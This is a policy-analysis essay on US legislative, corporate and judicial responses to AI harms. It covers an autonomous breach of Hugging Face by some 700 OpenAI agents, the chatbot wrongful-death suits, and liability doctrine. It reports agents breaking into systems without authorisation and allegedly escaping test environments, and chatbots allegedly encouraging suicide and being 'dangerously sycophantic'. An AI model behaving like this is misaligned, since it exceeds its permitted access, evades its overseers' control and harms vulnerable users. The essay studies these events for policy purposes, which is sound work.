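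The breach led to many bills, one subcommittee hearing and no law. If a majority had been willing to pass a bill, the lack of a law would suggest organised opposition, but House leaders did not hold a vote, so nobody can say whether that majority existed. The evidence suggests that the people who control the floor held up the bills, and they may have been responding to the industry, the president, their own beliefs or the approaching election.

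It is also early. Less than five months passed between Hugging Face's announcement and 4 December, whereas Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the standard example. A statute passed in late 2027 would be about as quick.

Congress can move faster when its leaders want to. On 29 October, the New York Times reported on links between the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues write that by the end of November, both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Members had already drafted several bills on chips, as they had on frontier safety. But the chip restrictions had the support of both parties' leaders, the defence bill could carry them, and the perceived threat was China.

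### Faster responses outside Congress

Companies acted before Congress did. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A company can pause such work quickly, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and can resume it whenever it chooses.

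The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is less clearly a response to the breach. An official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. California's attorney general took longer but did more, issuing a subpoena and then, four months after the breach, filing a lawsuit.

The most prominent political response was the accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. Blumenthal said at the next day's hearing that companies could stop being morally bound.

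Like the state frontier laws, the accord leaves companies to write most of their own safety rules. But a company that ignores the accord risks only embarrassment, not the fine it would risk in California for ignoring its own safety framework.

### Whether voluntary steps relieved the pressure

They may well have. In a 2000 study, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued that companies sometimes improve their conduct voluntarily to prevent a stricter law. If an industry does enough, the people who want a law no longer think it is worth campaigning for. The researchers found that toxic emissions fell faster in U.S. states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which is where companies had most reason to expect regulation.

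The timing of the accord fits this account, since it came a day before the hearing and five weeks before an election. Republicans who did not want a statute could cite it as a reason not to pass one. But there is little sign that it changed anyone's position. Hawley and Murphy announced their bill two days later, Cantwell published her framework within the week, and the House caucus formed in November. The accord cannot explain why the House failed to vote in September, because members had already gone home when the companies signed.

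On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", which is also hard to explain as simply an attempt to forestall regulation. Hawley was suspicious of such offers, objecting that the companies also wanted to help write the rules and to get an antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate. An established developer may well prefer a federal law it helped write to several state laws it had no part in.

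Because legislation was slow, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who sponsored the state frontier AI laws, asked the leading companies on 4 September to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They said that the pact should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

The accord's effect may be easier to judge in 2027. If Trump vetoes a bill or Republican senators block one, arguing that the companies have already committed to audits, the accord will have relieved some of the pressure for a law. It could instead add to that pressure if an auditor finds that a signatory has broken its promises, since supporters of a law could cite the finding as evidence.

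### Should Congress legislate on a vivid event?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran gave the classic warning against doing so in "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999). People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. When someone voices alarm about a recent event, others recall it more easily and become more alarmed themselves. Some doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous or ignorant. Each expression of concern makes the next more likely, whether or not the danger has grown. Campaigners whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" can start this process on purpose.

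One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York state built on a chemical dump. Residents' fears became national news in 1978, and in 1980 Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic sites. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the evidence of harm to residents' health was weak and that the money could have saved more lives elsewhere. They wanted to protect officials from sudden public demands and to give the public an accessible scientific database, so that people would depend less on each other's impressions.

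RedState makes a version of this argument about the Hawley–Murphy bill, calling heavy penalties premature and likely to slow American companies in a race with China. It compares the bill to holding a car maker liable when a robber uses its car to get away. The comparison works for criminals who use AI to write fraudulent emails, but it doesn't work well for the Hugging Face breach, because there was no human robber and the developer was running the agents itself.

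The polls show little sign here, either, of the cascade Kuran and Sunstein worried about, in which newly frightened voters push officials into hasty action. If there was a cascade, it ran among people who follow AI closely. In one week of September, a researcher resigned, OpenAI called for mandatory rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, after which Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Experts can influence one another's opinions as the public can, but these experts had a detailed technical review to read, which residents of Love Canal did not have in 1978.

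Of the bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest beyond what the breach showed. Crowell & Moring write that its definition of superintelligence includes the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation, which the July agents had already shown, along with several criteria that are harder to meet. Depending on how the criteria combine, the ban might cover existing models or might not cover any for years. A kill switch would have been of limited use in July, because OpenAI did not know for about a week that there were agents it needed to shut down.

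The case for acting is strongest for measures that address what failed. Aviation regulators investigate near misses because the fault that caused one may later cause a crash. The breach showed that a leading developer could lose track of hundreds of agents, and this would matter just as much if the story had been dull. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion article, proposes stricter controls on agents with more power to act, such as access to passwords or the ability to spend money. It also argues for mandatory incident reports with independent review, since the public learned so much about this case only because outside researchers could examine it.

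Kuran and Sunstein would have less to object to in that last proposal, because a reporting law restricts no model and gives officials the kind of shared record they recommended. Legislators could also learn from the reports whether the July breach was an isolated event or one of many, which they now have to guess from what companies choose to disclose.

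## Lawsuits over chatbots and the deaths of users

Families who blame chatbots for a relative's death have sued, talked to reporters and testified before Congress. The Hugging Face breach injured no one, so no bereaved relatives could testify about it. Most of what the public knows about the deaths comes from the families' legal complaints. The companies dispute these complaints, and no trial has yet tested them.

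### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became emotionally dependent on one character and withdrew from his family. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with the character. That October, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

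Her main claims were product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can win without proving that the company was careless if a defective design or missing warning caused the harm. Negligence requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. A wrongful-death claim lets relatives recover damages for a death caused by a defective product or negligence.

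American courts have usually dismissed suits that blame a song, film or game for a death, because the First Amendment protects ideas. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment also protects its users' right to receive a chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that she allowed the company to invoke its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company could have raised that question again with more evidence.

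Conway also treated the app as a product, but only where Garcia's claims concerned its design. Those would include a complaint that the app did not check users' ages, but not a complaint about an idea, such as a character's bleak view of life. Design and ideas are hard to separate in practice because a chatbot's design affects users mostly through what the chatbot writes. Classifying the app as a product matters because a well-developed body of law applies to products, including punitive damages in some cases, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) points out.

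In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, but did not disclose the terms. Character.AI and Google reached similar agreements with families in other states, though Dupré (2026) counted only one Character.AI settlement by late March in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, still listed her case as active in February. These accounts may differ because an agreement in principle does not close a case.

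### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son information about suicide methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

The family of a teenager who died by suicide argues, in part, that OpenAI could have stopped the teenager's conversations with its chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. The parents of Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient who died after reducing her medication, make a similar argument. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT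 Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* says they cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which let users override the guidance on medical advice but not the ban on reproducing copyrighted text. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI knew how to set firm limits, but weaker evidence that a firm limit would have worked, because a copied song lyric may be easier for software to recognise than a person in danger.

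OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 filing quoted by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had already been at risk for years. Causation may be the hardest part of the case for his parents, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which relieves others of liability, though there are exceptions. OpenAI has also called ChatGPT a "software based service". If judges agree, the product claims could fail altogether.

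In February 2026, a California judge coordinated the Raine case with similar ones in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions before trial, so families don't have to repeat the same disputes over documents. The first group had 12 cases, and more have joined. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

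### A verdict on social media, and more suits against OpenAI

The most important verdict so far came in a social media case. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had seriously harmed a young woman's mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll instead of on what other users posted, the same approach that got Garcia's claims past a motion to dismiss. Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict shows that a jury will accept an argument about design, but a chatbot's developer also has to answer for the text, because no other user wrote it.

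The number of suits has grown quickly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted 13 product-liability suits against AI companies on 7 November 2025, seven of them filed the day before. Some later suits concern people harmed by a chatbot's user. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that Adams misused the product, because the conversations were her son's.

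The son's estate sued separately in federal court, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let that suit continue alongside the state case over his mother's death. He decided only that the state case did not displace the federal one, although Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) could be read as reporting a ruling on OpenAI's responsibility. Seeborg reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others was a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

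Seven more suits concern a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If the families win, developers may have to decide which users to report to the police, which is a very different duty from putting a warning on an app.

State attorneys general have since sued OpenAI too, Florida's in June 2026 and those of eight other states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. A state that sues for deception does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, even though their party's president opposes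 most regulation of AI. The suits focus largely on children, but they also raise the Hugging Face breach, in which no one was injured, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### What a lawsuit adds to public concern

Reporters can interview a bereaved parent and a committee can call one as a witness, whereas a poll showing that most people worry about AI gives them no one to question. This is true whether or not people sympathise more with one victim than with statistics. Two bereaved parents, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued.

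A lawsuit can also bring out a company's internal documents. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can make the other hand over records and answer questions under oath. Seven suits filed in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", as Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2025, the Raines' lawyers promised to prove that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market, according to the headline of *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025). They would try to do so through discovery.

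So far, discovery has probably contributed less to public attention than the chatbot conversations that families found on their children's devices. Judges often keep discovery documents confidential until trial. Discovery also exposes plaintiffs to requests for private information. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial.

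The order of events helps to show which official responses the lawsuits could have caused.

| Date | Lawsuits | Officials and companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces new safety features the same day |
| January 2025 | | State senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243 in California |
| May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's case proceed | New York enacts a law on AI companions |
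| 14 August 2025 | | Reuters reports on Meta's internal rules for chatbots |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI publishes a post on helping people in distress |
| 11 September 2025 | | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry |
| 16 September 2025 | | Parents testify in the Senate |
| 13 October 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 243 |
| 28 October 2025 | | Senators introduce the GUARD Act |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
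| January 2026 | Garcia's case settles in principle | |

SB 243 was probably partly a result of Garcia's suit. Padilla introduced the bill three months after Garcia sued, she campaigned for it, and its provisions on suicide fit her complaint. The parents' Senate testimony could not have affected its passage, because California's legislature had finished voting before they spoke. The Raines sued about two weeks before the final votes, too late to have inspired the bill, though their suit may have made it harder to oppose or veto.

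It is harder to tell whether the lawsuits led to the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry. The commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children who use them. It can demand such information without suspecting a company of breaking the law, and it need not bring a case afterward. The orders came 16 days after the Raines sued, which looks like a response, but they also followed a Reuters report published less than two weeks before the suit. Reuters had reported that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry into Meta the next day. That report might have led to the commission's inquiry, and to the hearing Hawley chaired, without any lawsuit.

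The testimony is more clearly linked to the GUARD Act, which Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced six weeks later with parents beside them. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. The parents made the bill easier to present, although Hawley was already pursuing the subject. More than a year later, Congress had probably still not acted. In *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, published on 4 December, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) write that the eight attorneys general "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules".

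The parents seem to have influenced policy mainly by reaching legislators, regulators and journalists directly. This did not require AI to become a leading concern for voters, and it barely registered in Gallup's monthly polls while the number of lawsuits grew.

### What companies changed and what settlements leave undone

Companies changed their products faster than legislators changed the law. Character.AI announced new protections on the day Garcia sued and later gave teenagers a separate version of its model. On the morning of the Senate hearing, OpenAI announced a system for estimating users' ages. It then released parental controls, five weeks after the Raines sued. The timing strongly suggests that the suits and the attention around them sped up these changes, though OpenAI may already have been working on some of them.

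Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s is the largest change, since it removed the app's main feature for them. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. No single cause stands out, because the announcement came a day after the GUARD Act was introduced and while the Garcia case was heading for trial. The timing of GPT-4o's withdrawal from the consumer app in February 2026 is weaker evidence of outside pressure, because OpenAI regularly retires models and had a newer one to offer.

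A company can later reverse a voluntary change unless a settlement requires it to keep the change. Garcia settled about ten months before her trial was due to start, which spared her family a trial and gave them compensation sooner. The settlement also meant that no jury decided whether the app's design caused Sewell's death, no appeals court ruled on whether chatbot output is speech, and evidence that would have come out at trial could stay private.

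Conway's ruling still stands, but one federal trial judge's decision does not bind another. OpenAI has made use of this in Florida, where Conway also sits. Families of victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI over the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT was not a product and that the company was not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The families amended their claims, and on 25 November *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that OpenAI had again asked for dismissal, so 18 months after Conway's ruling the families were still arguing over whether a chatbot is a product.

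Some plaintiffs want more than damages. Charbel Habib and Soha Samaha, a Lebanese couple whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, are asking for damages and for restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until its safety has been independently verified (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Such an order would affect far more families than a payment would. It would also require one judge to decide, on evidence from a single case, a question that legislatures have argued over.

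### Objections to laws that follow the deaths

Privacy is the main objection to the GUARD Act. A company cannot verify children's ages without checking adults too, so everyone who wanted to use a chatbot might have to provide an identity document or a face scan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the bill a surveillance mandate. A leak of identity documents would be harmful, and more so if it linked names to conversations about illness, sex or debt. Character.AI and OpenAI have adopted their own age checks, which weakens the claim that checks are impractical but does not address the privacy objection.

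Asking companies to warn parents or the police raises a similar difficulty. Mathias Habib's parents say that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died. "ChatGPT had twenty-three days to warn a mother, but it never did," his mother said. Her complaint is very hard to answer in that case. But a system that could have warned her would have to monitor every teenager's conversations. Some teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot, or would have reason to fear a parent's reaction. A duty to warn that applied only to explicit statements of intent would be less intrusive and would still have covered the exchange she describes.

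The free-speech objection is stronger against some of the families' complaints than others. The Habibs also say that ChatGPT led their son from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism. Teenagers can borrow the same books from a library, and a law against discussing them would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. A rule requiring a chatbot to give a crisis line to someone who says he plans to kill himself would restrict much less speech.

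Critics also warn against making law from rare cases. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, compared with perhaps a few dozen deaths and injuries in the lawsuits. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely, because some of those people may have got help they would not have sought elsewhere. A strict law that led companies to end every conversation mentioning suicide could cause harm that families could not trace to its cause.

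The families and their supporters in Congress reply that a product, such as a car, can be defective even if most people use it safely. They add that companies had time to make chatbots safer voluntarily but made many changes only after someone sued. This is a good argument for a duty to have safeguards and report on how well they work. It is less persuasive for a complete ban, since we can't tell from a few terrible cases what all the other users would lose. Newsom made a similar distinction in October 2025, when he signed SB 243 and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it might in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

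Rules for minors would also not cover many of the people in the lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the five people whose deaths were at issue in the plaintiffs' request for coordination. They were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 years old, so the GUARD Act's ban would not have applied to three of them. Teenagers get most of the legislative attention, probably because far fewer politicians object to protecting children than to limiting what adults may discuss.

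### Chatbot laws and frontier laws compared

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people who might otherwise be misled that they are talking to a machine. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, has similar rules on suicide and disclosure. Washington and Oregon followed with companion-chatbot laws in 2026.

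| | Companion chatbots | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| **First state law** | New York, May 2025 | California, September 2025 |
| **Time to that law** | Under 7 months from Garcia's suit | Nearly 20 months from the introduction of SB 1047 |
| **California: bill introduced to bill signed** | About 8½ months (SB 243) | Nearly 9 months (SB 53) |
| **States with a law by 4 December 2026** | At least four | Three |
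| **Can an injured person sue under the California law?** | Yes, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | No |

California's legislature passed SB 243, on chatbots, and SB 53, on frontier safety, in the same session, and the two bills took almost the same time. The chatbot laws look much faster if the comparison starts with Garcia's suit for chatbots and SB 1047 for frontier safety. Frontier safety legislation fell behind because Newsom vetoed SB 1047. That bill would have required much more than SB 243 does, so its failure may reflect its contents more than a lack of victims.

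The presence of victims made a clearer difference to enforcement. SB 243 lets injured people sue, which none of the frontier laws does. Bills to override state AI laws also tend to make exceptions for child safety, as the Senate's compromise did in 2025 and the FRONTIER Act does. Legislators still weakened SB 243 despite a grieving mother's support. They removed a ban on reward techniques that keep users engaged, and some child-safety groups withdrew their support before the final vote.

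The deaths have led to more legislation than the Hugging Face breach, as the missing-victims explanation predicted, but lawmakers have had nearly two years longer to respond to them. No state had passed a companion-chatbot law in response to Garcia's suit when the suit was as old as the breach is now.

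## Courts and harms without a clear victim

The families suing over chatbots can point to a death and give the court a transcript. A judge would have much less evidence for most of the harms that frontier AI laws address, because those harms haven't happened yet or nobody can tell whom they have hurt. Even so, some politicians would rather rely on lawsuits than write safety rules.

### Why legislators leave questions to judges

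In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". He urged Congress not to give developers the exemption from liability that he said they wanted. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* shows that he was only partly right. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Bessent also departed from his own administration's position in March, when, according to The Fulcrum, the White House advised Congress in its framework to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers responsible when someone else misuses their tools.

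The political scientist Mark Graber offered one explanation for this kind of reliance on courts in "The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty" (1993). He argued that politicians often want judges to decide, especially on an issue that divides their own party. Party leaders can then avoid a position that would anger half their supporters, and they can blame the court for the result. This differed from the view of many scholars, who saw powerful judges as a threat to elected majorities. Graber's cases were slavery in the western territories, monopolies in the 1890s and abortion.

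Krishnan notes that Josh Hawley's demand for liability puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. A liability bill lets members of Congress respond to the July breach without deciding how safe a model has to be. If the bill requires "reasonable safeguards", judges and juries will have to work out what is reasonable.

But politicians can also prefer courts because they think courts do the job better. Dean Ball, a researcher who helped write the fairest of the SB 1047 polls, drafted a statute along these lines. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed transparency rules for frontier AI and a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. It would use the common law (the rules that judges build up case by case) to hold developers accountable. Judges rule after seeing what went wrong, which legislators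 writing rules for a new technology have to guess. However, the Institute for Law & AI warned the Senate in a statement that courts may respond slowly because they can rule only on the case in front of them.

One way to tell the two motives apart is to see whether politicians who praise lawsuits try to make them easier to win. Hawley has written a bill that would do so, while the White House framework would make some lawsuits harder to win.

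Gerald Rosenberg, another political scientist, doubted that courts could achieve much even when they tried. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), he pointed out that judges have no budget or police force of their own and depend on other officials to carry out their orders. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, but ten years later only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. The share passed 90% by the early 1970s, after Congress let the federal government sue school districts and withhold money from them.

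His argument has more force against some remedies than others. A court can collect damages from a solvent company without much help, but if it ordered a company to train models more safely, someone would have to check compliance for years, and judges have no technical staff. Michael McCann replied in *Rights at Work* (1994) that litigation can help a movement even when it loses, because it attracts members and press coverage. The chatbot suits support McCann's view, since the families influenced legislators before any trial. But the families had a personal loss to describe, unlike people worried about a future catastrophe.

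### Standing

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has a concrete injury, and a risk that has not materialised rarely counts. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue for damages over the false label. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the label.

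A frontier model that slightly raises everyone's risk of death leaves a plaintiff in a weaker position than those 6,332 people, who at least had false records in their names. A Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate named Hunt asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it adopted safety measures, alleging harm to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he relied partly on warnings about AI by industry leaders, including Sam Altman. Midpage's case summary, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), reports that in September 2025 the judge found that he lacked standing but let him rewrite four of his five claims. An executive's admission that a technology is dangerous may help to prove negligence, but it doesn't show that the danger has injured a particular person in Hawaii.

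State courts can set looser rules, and the first suit by an advocacy group over the Hugging Face breach takes advantage of this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST wants an order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and change what the group calls unsafe development practices. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

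California's computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of an affected system sue, but the company hacked here was Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST therefore also relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff who has lost money or property sue over a business practice that breaks another law. It claims it lost the staff time and money it diverted to explaining the breach to regulators and the public.

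That theory would probably fail in federal court. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by doctors opposed to an abortion drug, saying that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing". In 2023, however, California's Supreme Court let a medical association sue an insurer under the Unfair Competition Law because the association had spent staff time countering the insurer's policy. LASST therefore has a reasonable argument. If it succeeds, a group with a few employees could bring a case about a harm that nobody else wants to litigate.

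Hugging Face evidently does not want to sue OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* says that Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach and has no part in the suit. Companies often have good reasons not to sue a larger company whose business they need, so even a harm with an identifiable victim may not reach a judge.

State attorneys general avoid most of this difficulty because legislatures authorise them to sue on the public's behalf. By mid-August, more than a dozen had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over the marketing of ChatGPT. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's summary of the case, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), quotes the state's allegation that "users have lost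 critical thinking skills". Any one user would struggle to notice such a loss, let alone prove it, but Florida can bring the claim for all of them.

Dickinson Wright adds that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails". If a judge agreed, one state court would impose a duty close to the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The firm also quotes an allegation, referring to late September, about agents escaping test environments, so Florida must have expanded its case after filing it.

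### Duty

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff with standing must also show that the developer owed her a duty of care and fell short of it. Suppose an AI agent knocks out a cloud provider for a day, and 50,000 online shops lose sales. Courts generally don't allow people to recover purely financial losses in negligence from a defendant with whom they had no prior relationship. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The shops would probably recover nothing, though the cloud provider could perhaps sue.

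The agent's independence also complicates liability. An employer pays for harm that its employees wrongfully cause at work, and some scholars would treat AI agents like employees. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent can't commit one because it currently has no legal duties of its own. A simpler route is to treat the agent as a tool. Dickinson Wright cites a leading summary of American agency law under which a program is an instrument of the person using it.

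Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", in a section quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. American courts impose it on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to extend it to AI makers under current law. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that a developer was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding a model, while the industry is still working out what careful practice looks like.

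Developers can't avoid liability just by setting a low standard and meeting it. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. State frontier AI laws may also help plaintiffs. A jury can learn from a published safety framework what a developer thought it should be doing, and from an audit that it didn't do it.

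### Causation

A terrorist group might release a pathogen after getting help from a frontier model, textbooks, a second model and a trained biologist. Relatives of the dead would have to show that the attack would probably not have happened without the first model, and persuade the court that the terrorists' crime didn't break the chain of causation.

Without good evidence about the particular attack, the relatives might have to argue from probabilities. Let *b* be the yearly chance of such an attack without the model and *m* the chance that the model adds. If an attack happens, the probability that the model was responsible is *m*/(*b* + *m*). A civil plaintiff has to show a probability above one half, so *m* must be larger than *b*. If *b* is 2 in 1,000 and *m* is 1 in 1,000, the probability is one third. The relatives lose every time, and the developer pays nothing even though its model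 causes a third of the expected harm. If *m* were 3 in 1,000, the probability would be 60%, and the developer would owe full damages every time, including for the attacks its model didn't cause. Liability therefore gives the developer too little incentive to prevent harm when *m* is below *b*, and too much when *m* is above it.

Chat logs could settle the question in a real case, as they may in the suits over shootings. They would help less with an open model, because anyone can download it and run it privately. Axios lists the parties who might share the blame for an agent's actions: the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent, and the user. Contracts add to the confusion. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

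A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would address part of this problem by treating the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses, and allow "joint and several" liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. These rules would help a victim who knows that AI caused her injury but not which company in the chain was at fault, though they wouldn't help with the calculation above, where it is unclear whether AI made any difference.

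### Proof held by the developer

The developer usually has the best evidence about an AI incident. The public knows how some 700 agents attacked Hugging Face in July largely because outside researchers could examine the case. A plaintiff can demand a developer's records in discovery, but only after filing a case that a judge allows to proceed. Someone who has not noticed a harm, or who thinks an ordinary hacker caused it, will not sue the developer. The RubyGems attack, which researchers only later tied to OpenAI's agents, shows how easily this can happen.

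Plaintiffs don't always need to understand how the model works. Anat Lior, a law professor, gave Axios the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A court can infer from the event alone that something was wrong with the car. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. It works poorly for a hiring tool that ranks one qualified applicant below another, because an outsider can't see that anything unusual has happened.

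LASST benefits from suing over an unusually well-documented incident. It alleges that OpenAI switched off the safeguards that restrict harmful cyber activity during the tests and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. A public incident report can give a plaintiff this kind of detail before discovery starts, but California's anonymised summaries under SB 53 rarely will.

### Damages larger than the company can pay

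The final hurdle is that even a plaintiff who can prove everything cannot recover more than the developer is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a developer worth $100 billion would expect to pay only $100 million a year. In general, a company worth *W* that has a chance *p* of causing harm *H* expects to pay *p* times the smaller of *W* and *H*.

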